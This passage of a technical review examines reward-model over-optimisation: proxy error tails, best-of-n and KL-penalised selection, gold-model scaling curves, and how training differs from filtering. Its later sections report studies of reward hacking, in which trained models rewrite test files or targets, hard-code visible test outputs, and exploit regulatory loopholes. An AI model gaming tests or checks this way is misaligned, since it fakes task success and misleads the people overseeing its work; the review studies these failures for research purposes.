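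With a penalty of β = 0.1 per nat, a sequence as improbable as this one would have to score more than 130 points above average to be worth producing, but it scored only about 2 or 3 points above. This is good evidence against an easily found, enormous reward. However, the search maximised reward and ignored probability, whereas a penalised policy is trained to balance the two. A sequence with a log-probability of −50 would need to score only about 5 points above average. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they can't rule out a tail heavy enough to cause trouble. They also leave open the possibility that the private reward models in earlier over-optimisation experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

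### Best-of-Tails measures something else

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate a tail index for each prompt and use it to decide how hard to select. They divide rewards by a maximum so that each score r lies between 0 and 1, and assume that near the top

P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

They estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r), using the top √N of N scores. They call the tail heavy when κ is large.

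A large κ means that many scores lie close to the maximum. If the formula held over the whole range, half the answers would score within 0.001 of the maximum with κ = 10, while half would score below 0.07 with κ = 0.1. Whatever κ is, scores with a maximum are light-tailed in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues, and a KL-penalised optimum always exists. The generalised Pareto shape is ξ = −κ, so a distribution with a larger κ is further from a power law.

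The index can classify a heavy-tailed score as light-tailed. Suppose raw rewards follow the x^(−3) power law up to a maximum of 1,000, and we draw 1,024 answers. The top 32 typically score between about 3 and 14, far below the maximum, and the estimate of κ is only about 0.002.

The selection rule then picks one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), where α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

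When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weights grow almost exponentially with the score, as in Soft best-of-n. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and the weights grow only linearly, as under a chi-squared penalty. For the power-law rewards, with κ₀ = 0.1, α would be about 1.02, so the method would use nearly its most aggressive setting.

Hsu and colleagues justify the rule with an approximation that is unreliable when selection is strong. Their bound multiplies the reward model's error by a distortion factor, √(1 + χ²). For exponential weights and large κ, they approximate this factor as 1 + 1/(4λ²κ), which gives 251 for κ = 10 and λ = 0.01. The exact value under their model is 1.25. The approximation is wrong because it omits terms as large as those it keeps. With κ = 0.1 and the same λ, the exact value is about 164,000. So at this λ, distortion is far more severe for κ = 0.1, which is in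 the regime they call light-tailed, where they recommend stronger selection.

They plot estimates of κ for 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with 1,024 answers per prompt. The estimates range widely, from what they call light tails to heavy ones. They set κ₀, defined as the median estimate, to 0.1 here, so a typical prompt is well towards the light end of their scale. Each estimate has a standard error of about 18% of its value, so sampling noise alone would produce some spread, but not a wide one.

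The rule may still work well in practice. Hsu and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. When Mistral-7B answered MATH problems and Gemma-RM scored the answers, the rule beat best-of-n, Soft best-of-n and the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues. In other combinations, it only matched best-of-n or the pessimistic method.

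These comparisons don't show that the tail estimate caused the gains. A prompt with the median κ gets α = 1.5, while the competing methods use exponential weights, linear weights or the single highest score. Using α = 1.5 for every prompt might do as well. Comparing the rule with that fixed setting would separate the benefit of estimating the tail from the benefit of a moderate α.

### Current reward models

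*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) tests Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. A small Llama model wrote two partial solutions to a problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and the researchers collected 5,000 reward scores for each. The bulk of each distribution was often skewed, but its upper tail closely followed a truncated normal distribution. These samples are closer to the right base distribution than random tokens are, because all the scores in each set share the same starting text. But they cover only two starting points and, again, only the score.

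The score's tail is also a poor predictor of whether best-of-n will fail. Gui and colleagues analysed public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and 13 reward models, and tested which measures predict when limiting the number of draws helps on held-out prompts. A measure of how widely the top scores spread had an AUC of 0.355 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction), though its uncertainty interval includes 0.5. The average true value of the top-scoring eighth of answers, relative to the overall average, had an AUC of 0.983, and rank accuracy, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, had an AUC of 0.972.

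Gui and colleagues suggest examining the error directly by plotting log P(U > t) against t for wrong answers only. A wrong answer has V = 0, so its score is its error. As t grows, the curve gets steeper if the error is normal, becomes straight if it is exponential, and flattens if it is heavy-tailed.

The scores that Yano and colleagues collected for 10,000 answers per problem come with correctness labels, so they are well suited to testing whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The published fit tests do not settle the question. They cover only MATH answers from Pythia-12B, and Yano and colleagues conclude from them that the distributions used in extreme value theory, which include light-tailed, heavy-tailed and bounded ones, describe real reward scores reasonably well.

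Even 10,000 answers per problem are barely enough to estimate the tail's shape. If 9,000 answers are wrong, the top 1% of those gives 90 scores, and the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.12. We could recognise an x^(−2) tail, which has ξ = 0.5, but could not reliably distinguish an x^(−5) tail from an exponential one. Analysing many problems together would be more precise if their tails had similar shapes.

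## Do measured over-optimisation curves fit the selection arguments?

Most tail studies measured only scores. Other experiments record a stand-in for true value as selection on a proxy gets stronger. In several of them, true value as measured by the stand-in rises and then falls. Proxy error that is independent of true value and has a log-concave density cannot produce this pattern.

### Gold models and proxies

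Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every strength of selection, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true value. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of them. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

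Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the average gold score of the base model to zero. The gold score R then followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger α makes the curve rise faster, and a larger β makes it fall earlier and more steeply. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial rather than deriving them, and they note that the second formula has infinite slope at d = 0 and so probably fails there.

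The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For a proxy whose gold score peaks at n = 100, it gives:

| Draws n | Gain in gold score, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |
| 10,000,000 | −9% |

The peak is flat enough that missing the best n by a factor of ten loses only 8% to 14% of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the new results well. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

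If z is an answer's proxy rank converted to a standard normal scale, then for large n the winner lies near z = √(2 log n), which is roughly √2·d. The formula therefore implies a regression curve in which answers at z have an average gold score of about αz/√2 − βz²/2. This curve bends gradually over the whole upper range, unlike the earlier example in which only the top 1% of answers were worthless. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

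Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter answer writer with a 6-billion-parameter one raised the starting gold score and reduced the gain from selection, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. For best-of-n, this means the peak came at almost the same n, so the two regression curves probably began to fall at similar ranks.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same change. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Any two rules that select on the score alone have the same regression curve, which would explain the similarity. Reinforcement learning can also change which answers the model gives at a fixed score, which could explain the higher peak.

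The second formula also describes some methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences between model answers and human ones instead of a gold score, and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit in KL divergence. The downturn therefore also occurs without a gold reward model.

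### The downturn puzzle

Gao and colleagues also derived how the gold score would change if the proxy differed from it only by noise. If the gold score is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, the average gold score at a given proxy score lies on the rising straight line derived earlier. They prove that the same line holds approximately if the noise is not normal but stays within narrow limits. In both cases, the gold score must keep rising with the proxy score. Since the measured gold score fell, they conclude that either the noise does not meet these assumptions or another Goodhart effect is present.

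The conflict extends to every independent error with a log-concave density, because the regression curve then never falls. Gui and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any independent error whose density is not log-concave, some true value with only two levels makes the regression curve fall somewhere. Averaging over prompts does not explain the downturn either, because if best-of-n never lowers true value on any single prompt, it cannot lower the average.

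That leaves three kinds of error that could produce the curves.

- The error is independent of true value and has a heavy upper tail.
- The error is independent and light-tailed but lumpy, like the earlier error that was 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise.
- The error depends on true value, or on features of the answer that are related to it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn to the extremal effect. Their example is a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and continues to reward length past the point where it helps. In this example the error depends on the true value. But independent heavy-tailed error also weakens the relation between score and true value at extreme scores, so calling the downturn extremal does not show which kind of error caused it. Length is also unlikely to explain all of the over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization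 in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a correction for length to the training objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence, as mentioned earlier, but they did not sample the reward models from the 2022 experiments.

Gao and colleagues treat the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α as the regressional part of the shortfall, and β as mostly the extremal part. Their interpretation of the gap depends on the proxy's scale. They had already rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's preferences on a validation set, which should remove most of the regressional gap. Any remaining gap may instead reflect poor calibration at high scores.

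### What would separate the explanations

The position of a peak is little help in identifying the kind of error that caused it. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with independent Student t errors, in which true value ranged from −√3 to √3, with a baseline of zero. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, true value peaked at n = 12 when its correlation with the score was 0.5, and at n = 32 when the correlation was 0.95. When they instead used normal error that was wider for worse answers, the peaks lay between n = 4 and n = 32 for correlations from 0.5 to 0.8, so a peak at n = 12 could have come from either kind of error.

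The level to which true value falls is more informative, because independent error of any shape cannot push it below baseline. In the simulation where worse answers had wider errors, true value fell by 1.94 between its peak and n = 512 at a correlation of 0.5. No answer is worth more than 1.73, so true value must have ended below the baseline of zero. Even at a correlation of 0.8, where the reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly, true value fell by 0.60 from its peak.

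If the 2022 formula holds up to n = 60,000, a gold score that peaks before about n = 32 should have fallen below its baseline of zero by that point. Measuring a gold score below zero there would rule out independence, whatever the shape of the tail.

The shape of the decline also differs. For a bounded true value and an independent error with tail x^(−ν), Gui and colleagues show that the remaining gain eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), apart from slowly changing factors. With ν = 3, each 60-fold increase in n, such as from 1,000 to 60,000 draws, would cut the gain to about a quarter of its previous value, so the curve flattens as it approaches the baseline. Under the best-of-n formula, the decline does not flatten, because each extra nat eventually lowers the gain by about β. The formula's successful prediction at n = 60,000 therefore fits an error that depends on the true value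 somewhat better than an independent power-law error, but a tail with a large ν could look similar over this range.

A gold model can score many answers with little compute, so we could also test directly whether the proxy's error is independent of the gold score. For a single prompt, we could sort answers by gold score, divide them into bands and compare the distribution of the proxy's error in each. Under independence, the distributions would match once the proxy score was rescaled in the same way for every band. If they matched, their upper tails would show whether the error was heavy-tailed. If the errors were most spread out in the band with the lowest gold scores, that would be the mechanism behind the race between right and wrong answers that Yano and colleagues describe. Gao and colleagues report only average curves, which do not show these distributions.

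### How the peak grows with training data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β change with the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for a formula relating the peak gold score to the amount of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For best-of-n, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. For exponential tilting, they reweighted the same stored answers instead of training a new policy.

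They fitted the peak gain in gold score by

a + b·√(log M).

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data adds a little less than the last. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds 0.42b, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 adds 0.34b. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak height that each fit explains.

| Proxy, labels and selection method | √(log M) | log M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
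| 0.6 billion, exact labels, tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

For the smallest proxy with exact labels, fits in √M and M reached only 0.803 and 0.571 under best-of-n. So the peak does grow slowly with the amount of data, but it is much less clear whether it grows with log M or √(log M). Over the tested range, √(log M) differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of the total rise. Aouad and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for √(log M) with the two larger proxies and exact labels, but none with the smallest.

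Increasing M, the number of comparisons, also increases the number of prompts and the length of training. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so M = 600 means two prompts and M = 300,000 means 1,000. Each proxy saw its data once, in batches of 600, so its weights were updated once at the smallest M and 500 times at the largest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of more labels, more varied prompts and longer training, any of which could change the regression curve.

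The theory behind the formula starts from a pool of possible answers whose gold scores are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Someone compares M pairs, chosen without knowing the scores, and then picks an answer to a new prompt with a KL budget of K. The expected gain is at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the familiar limit for a normal reward. The part with M comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any other answers. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which grows like the square root of the logarithm of 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons, made up of every pair within a small group of answers, that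 achieves a gain of the same form with pM replaced by p√(2M).

This bound holds however complex the reward model is, but it assumes that gold scores are independent, so learning that one answer is good tells us nothing about a similar one. That rules out generalisation, the ability that makes a reward model useful. In the experiment, the model wrote new answers to new prompts, so the theorem, taken literally, would predict almost no gain. The proxies succeeded because they generalised from old answers to new ones. The theory suggested the formula, but the formula's good fit does not confirm the theory's assumptions.

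The theory also does not explain the downturn. It assumes that each answer's proxy score is its average gold score given the comparisons. The expected gold score of the chosen answer then equals its expected proxy score, so a larger KL budget can never do harm. Aouad and colleagues advise raising K in step with log(pM) to avoid over-optimisation, but any harm must come from a proxy that is worse than this ideal one.

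They checked the normality assumption on four prompts, using all 8,192 gold scores for each. All four distributions had a longer lower tail than upper tail, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a normal distribution has zero). The distribution farthest from normal, for a creative-writing prompt, also had heavier tails than a normal distribution, with an excess kurtosis of 1.19. These checks cover the gold score, not the proxy's error, but the test set contains over a million answers with both scores, so the same data could be used to compare errors by gold-score band.

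### An audit of true value by proxy rank

Gui and colleagues used problems whose answers a program can check, instead of relying on a gold model. For each prompt, they ranked a fixed pool of answers by proxy score, then averaged correctness at each rank across prompts. These averages estimate the regression curve, which the rank formula converts into the accuracy of best-of-n.

In one experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems, and four reward models scored them. For each reward model and problem set, a curve shows how accuracy changes with n, the number of answers from which the highest-scoring one is picked. None of the eight curves had a statistically supported downturn when the reward models were given both question and answer, and only the curve for Tulu-3 8B on MATH had one when they were given the answer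 alone. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The 1% of answers that Tulu-3 8B scored highest were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average.

A control experiment casts doubt on whether the missing question caused the failure. Gui and colleagues kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a notice that it had been omitted. The peak moved to n = 96, and the fall after it was within the noise. The answer-only version had presented the answer as if the user had written it, so the change of format may have caused the failure instead. Having little information about the question need not make the regression curve turn down, though an unfamiliar input can.

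The warning sign used for the public pools of 32 answers per prompt mentioned earlier was the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four top-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32. It was negative in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy (0.5 is chance) | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 |
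|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |

Four of the six reward models score wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so picking the higher-scoring of just two samples already lowers accuracy. Most of these failures therefore don't depend on the extreme tail, which explains why rank accuracy predicted them about as well as the tail excess did. A budget cap was also useful in only 9 of 130 held-out tests, so the data could hardly separate the two predictors.

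The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run as valid code, define the requested function and include documentation. The sign of the tail excess also changed with the model that wrote the programs. For the reward model Eurus-7B, the excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A value of n that is safe for one pairing of program-writing model and reward model may therefore be unsafe for another.

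Gui and colleagues read the best n from the estimated best-of-n curve. Smoothed estimates of the regression curve gave a best n of 3 or 4 for the Tulu failure on MATH, close to the exact value of 3. For the ordinary question-and-answer version, they ranged from 6 to 45, while the exact value was 68. The method locates the best n well when the curve really turns down, but poorly when the curve is nearly flat and the choice of n matters little.

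They also infer from a best n of 3 that the regression curve turns near the 75th percentile, because the effect of an additional draw depends most on the curve near rank n/(n + 1). This inference can be far off. In the example where only the top 1% of answers are worthless, the best n is 9 or 10, which would place the turn near the 90th percentile instead of the 99th.

For the budget rule, they split each combination's prompts into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, the rule capped n at the value that had worked best on that half. Otherwise it left n at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half, and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

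| Method | Gain over best-of-32, all 65 combinations | Gain on the six with negative tail excess |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | 0.85 points | 9.2 points |
| Soft best-of-n on ranks | 0.68 points | 9.2 points |

Nearly all of the cap's average gain comes from the six programming cases, and four of those gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Soft best-of-n, with its strength also tuned on half the prompts, did about as well. In four of the six cases the best n is 1, which amounts to not using that reward model for programming.

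### What the studies settle, and how far they reach

On programming tasks, best-of-32 was clearly worse than a single answer when the reward model was Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B or Nemotron-340B. Independent error cannot cause this, so in these cases the error must depend on whether the program is correct.

The evidence rules out independent log-concave error for the 2022 curves, but does not establish what kind of error produced them. Dependence between the error and the true value is the more plausible cause, because the curves bend gradually and reward models often give higher scores for some surface feature of an answer. None of the three studies compares the tails of the error at different levels of true value, so undetected heavy tails remain possible. Together the studies show that a downturn is not inevitable at practical n. Whether one occurs depends on the reward model, the task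 and the source of the answers, and better reward models delay it or make it milder.

A gold score is itself a proxy, and it can be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. One prompt in the 2022 experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a wrong answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out the gap between gold labels and what people want.

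This omission probably makes the curves look too favourable. Suppose a person's judgement has variance 1, the gold score is that judgement plus independent normal error with variance 0.5, and the proxy score is the gold score plus further independent normal error with variance 0.5. For each unit that selection raises the proxy score, the gold score rises by 0.75 but the person's judgement rises by only 0.5. The gold model and the proxies in the 2022 study also share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that the gold score would not reveal. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using gold and proxy models from different families, and the correctness checks of Gui and colleagues largely avoid it.

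The studies also differ in how much of the upper tail they reach.

| Study | Stand-in for true value | Largest n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model, 6 billion parameters | 60,000 | 10.0 |
| Aouad and colleagues | Gold reward model, 70 billion parameters | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| Gui and colleagues, MATH and GSM8K | Correctness | 256 | 4.5 |
| Gui and colleagues, public pools | Correctness | 32 | 2.5 |

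Even at n = 60,000, best-of-n mostly picks answers from about the top 1 in 60,000. So these curves, like the samples of scores, give almost no information about the much rarer outputs that a policy trained under a KL penalty could exploit.

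## Do the results carry over when a network is trained on the proxy?

Filtering a network's outputs leaves the network unchanged, so the earlier theorems apply exactly. Training on the proxy changes the weights, and with them the probability of every output. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes both methods as approximating, in principle, the same KL-regularised optimum. For a trained network, we can rely on that only if three premises hold:

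- The network can represent the optimised distribution.
- Training reaches that distribution.
- Training prefers one output to another only because of its score.

### Can the network represent the optimum?

The policy that Kwa and colleagues construct in Theorem 3 needs token probabilities that a real network may not be able to produce. In the worked example, the network would have to recognise partial texts whose chance of ending in an extreme reward is as small as 10⁻¹⁴.

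*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that people reuse. Standard networks give every permitted text some positive probability, so the difficulty is getting the probabilities right. An exact example with five outputs and two proxies shows the effect a restriction can have.

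| Output | Base probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimisation, the expected true value is 0.31. Flexible optimisation uses exponential tilting over all five outputs, with λ up to 20. The restricted family represents prompt revision. It can only multiply the five probabilities by exp(tf), where t lies between −2 and 2, and f is fixed at −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e.

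Under proxy A, tilting raises expected true value to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40 at λ = 20. Best-of-n reaches 0.68 at n = 8 and then falls towards 0.10, the value of output e. The restricted family ends at 0.60, but only because the range of t is limited. Its true value has already peaked by t = 1.8, and it drops to 0.29 if we extend the range to t = 5. Tilting would also approach 0.10 if λ kept growing, so the three final values depend largely on where each method stops.

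Proxy B's largest overestimate is for output a, which is already common. Drawing two outputs and keeping the one with the higher proxy score lowers expected true value from 0.31 to 0.18. The restricted family ends with an expected true value of 0.04 and an average proxy score of 0.87. At the same proxy score, tilting has an expected true value of 0.19. The restricted family does worse because it cannot make output a more likely without making output c, the best of the five, less likely. A network that cannot represent the optimum may therefore do better or worse than the theorems predict.

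Wahi relies on published observations and reports no new experiments on language models. In one observation, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary the judge favored, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Does training reach the optimum?

A training run learns only from the outputs it samples. In the power-law example, the base model produces a reward above a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so a billion samples would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of including one. Training could still reach such rewards gradually, if learning from outputs with moderately high rewards made extreme ones more likely, but we can't determine whether this happens from theorems about the base distribution.

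Working in stages does take training further than sampling can. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n on a task where models write programs that draw graphics. Using linear extrapolation, the paper estimates that an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples per task to match later checkpoints from the same run. That corresponds to about 13 to 17 nats of KL divergence under best-of-n, which is beyond all the measured best-of-n curves. For maths problems, the paper cites earlier work in which 100 to 1,000 samples were enough.

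Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared training with search, using the same number of sampled outputs for each. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed known loopholes. Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed strategies without being asked to look for loopholes, and a simulator scored them. After each successful exploit, a new rule closed the loophole, and the model was given the growing list of rules.

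| Method | Share of the known loopholes found |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% |
| Best-of-n | 54% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of rules | 43% |

Best-of-n was not given the new rules and did not update the weights, so comparing it with reinforcement learning does not isolate the effect of updating the weights. Repeated prompting was given the rules but left the weights unchanged, so the gap of 18 percentage points between it and reinforcement learning is better evidence that updating the weights extended the search. The paper also highlights a 25-fold difference in score between repeated prompting and reinforcement learning, but that figure comes from a single environment.

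Where a run ends up depends on more than the base model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes and measured how many training steps passed before at least half of the sampled programs exploited one. Models that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Runs from the same model diverged when the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of samples per problem changed, and even repeated runs with the same settings differed.

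More samples per problem can make exploitation start earlier. An exploit with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples and a 6.2% chance among 64. The order of the problems also affects the timing. Deng and colleagues used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four orderings, which delayed the onset of exploitation by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones. All eight orderings used the same problems, so someone reasoning from the base distribution alone would make the same prediction for all of them.

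### Does training treat equal scores equally?

Suppose the proxy score is 1 if a program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Some passing programs do the task, and others, called false passes here, do not. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes the related conjecture that models take shortcuts partly because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by guessing and checking.

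Suppose that, on one problem, the base model writes a correct program 30% of the time and an incorrect program that passes 1% of the time. If we keep only the programs that pass, 1/31 of them, or 3.2%, are incorrect. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking gives the same 3.2% whenever at least one program passes. Exponential tilting also leaves 3.2% of passing programs incorrect, because it multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor. As n grows, the chance that best-of-n returns a correct program rises from 30% toward 97% and never falls.

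Best-of-n can change the share of passes that are false across several problems, even though the share within each problem stays the same. For example, a benchmark might have an easy problem, where 50% of draws are correct passes and 0.5% are false passes, and a hard problem, where 0.1% are correct passes and 1% are false passes. With one draw per problem, 2.9% of all passes are false. With 100 draws per problem, 37% are false, because best-of-n then usually returns a pass for the hard problem too, and most passes on that problem are false.

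Training can change the share even within one problem. In the simplest model of training, each possible program i has its own adjustable number θᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(θᵢ). Let J be the pass rate. The gradient of J with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(1 − J) for a passing program and −pᵢJ for a failing one. For two passing programs i and j, gradient ascent therefore changes log(pᵢ/pⱼ) at the rate

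(pᵢ − pⱼ)(1 − J).

Whichever of the two is already more common gains on the other, although they have the same score.

The result depends on how the correct passes are spread out. In both rows of the table, the base model passes 31% of the time, and one false pass accounts for 1% of its outputs. The other 69% is split evenly among 690 failures.

| Correct programs in the base model | False share of passes under filtering | False share after training to a 94% pass rate | Correct outputs after training |
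|---|---|---|---|
| One program with probability 30% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 94% |
| 300 programs with probability 0.1% each | 3.2% | 97% | 3% |

In the second row, the false pass is ten times as common as any single correct program, so training favours it over each of them. Accuracy falls from 30% to 3% while the pass rate triples. Filtering the same base model's outputs would have raised accuracy to 97%.

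A KL penalty removes this preference if training converges. The penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, which returns the false share to 3.2%. Without a penalty, every distribution over passing programs is optimal, so the one the network reaches depends on the path of training.

A real network's outputs share weights, rather than each program having its own number, so reinforcing a trick on one problem can make it more likely on others. Deng and colleagues found signs of this in an environment where programs could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that passed only those tests were ordinary wrong solutions, and few clearly hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coding came to dominate, although selection on the score alone would have left the ratio of hard-coded to ordinary wrong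 solutions unchanged within each problem.

### A model that learned to pass without solving

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which false passes are easy to count. The model must reach a target number by applying arithmetic to a given set of numbers. It can rewrite both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. The proxy score is whether the test passes, while the true value is whether the model's expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the reward by changing the target or by making the test always report success.

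They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those were false, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. They fine-tuned smaller models on the kept solutions and then trained them with reinforcement learning on the proxy score, plus a small reward for correct formatting.

After fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, 96.3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's outputs were false passes when it always chose the most likely next token, and 85.0% when it sampled normally. So at least 85% of its passes were false in either case, compared with 1.2% in the fine-tuning data.

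Removing the false passes before fine-tuning prevented this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then almost never cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy tested. This is strong evidence that the few false passes started the cheating in that model. But Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, six did not learn to cheat and got better at the real task.

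The models that cheated also used different tricks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, almost always replaced the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had only reinforcement learning, changed the target in every false pass. Both tricks earn full reward, so the score cannot explain why the models used different ones. The models differ in both size and training, so we cannot attribute the difference to fine-tuning alone.

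The effect also spread to problems outside the training task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed each model a few of the tests and asked another language model to judge which passing programs cheated. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing programs judged to cheat rose from 3% before this training to 38% after, mostly through hard-coding the visible tests. The judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, but the rise is large. Filtering answers to arithmetic puzzles could not cause this, because it doesn't change the model's answers to other problems.

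Training on tests does not always produce many programs that cheat successfully. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 programs from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Sixty contained a cheating pattern such as hard-coded sample outputs, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. The other was among the 566 programs that passed, but it also included a correct general solution. Because the tests were hidden, this model had little to gain from memorising examples, whereas the model in the arithmetic task could rewrite the test.

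### Selecting among trained networks

We can also treat whole trained networks as the candidates, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest. Suppose an engineer trains 20 networks with the same recipe and different random seeds, then keeps the one with the highest accuracy on 10,000 validation images not used in training. The runs are independent draws from one distribution of trained networks, so the best-of-n formula applies exactly, however complex the networks are and whatever weights each run ended with.

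If the networks average 95% accuracy, validation on 10,000 images adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. Assuming that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and that true accuracy and noise are independent and normal, the network with the highest validation accuracy scores about 0.45 points above average on validation, but its true accuracy is only about 0.08 points above average.

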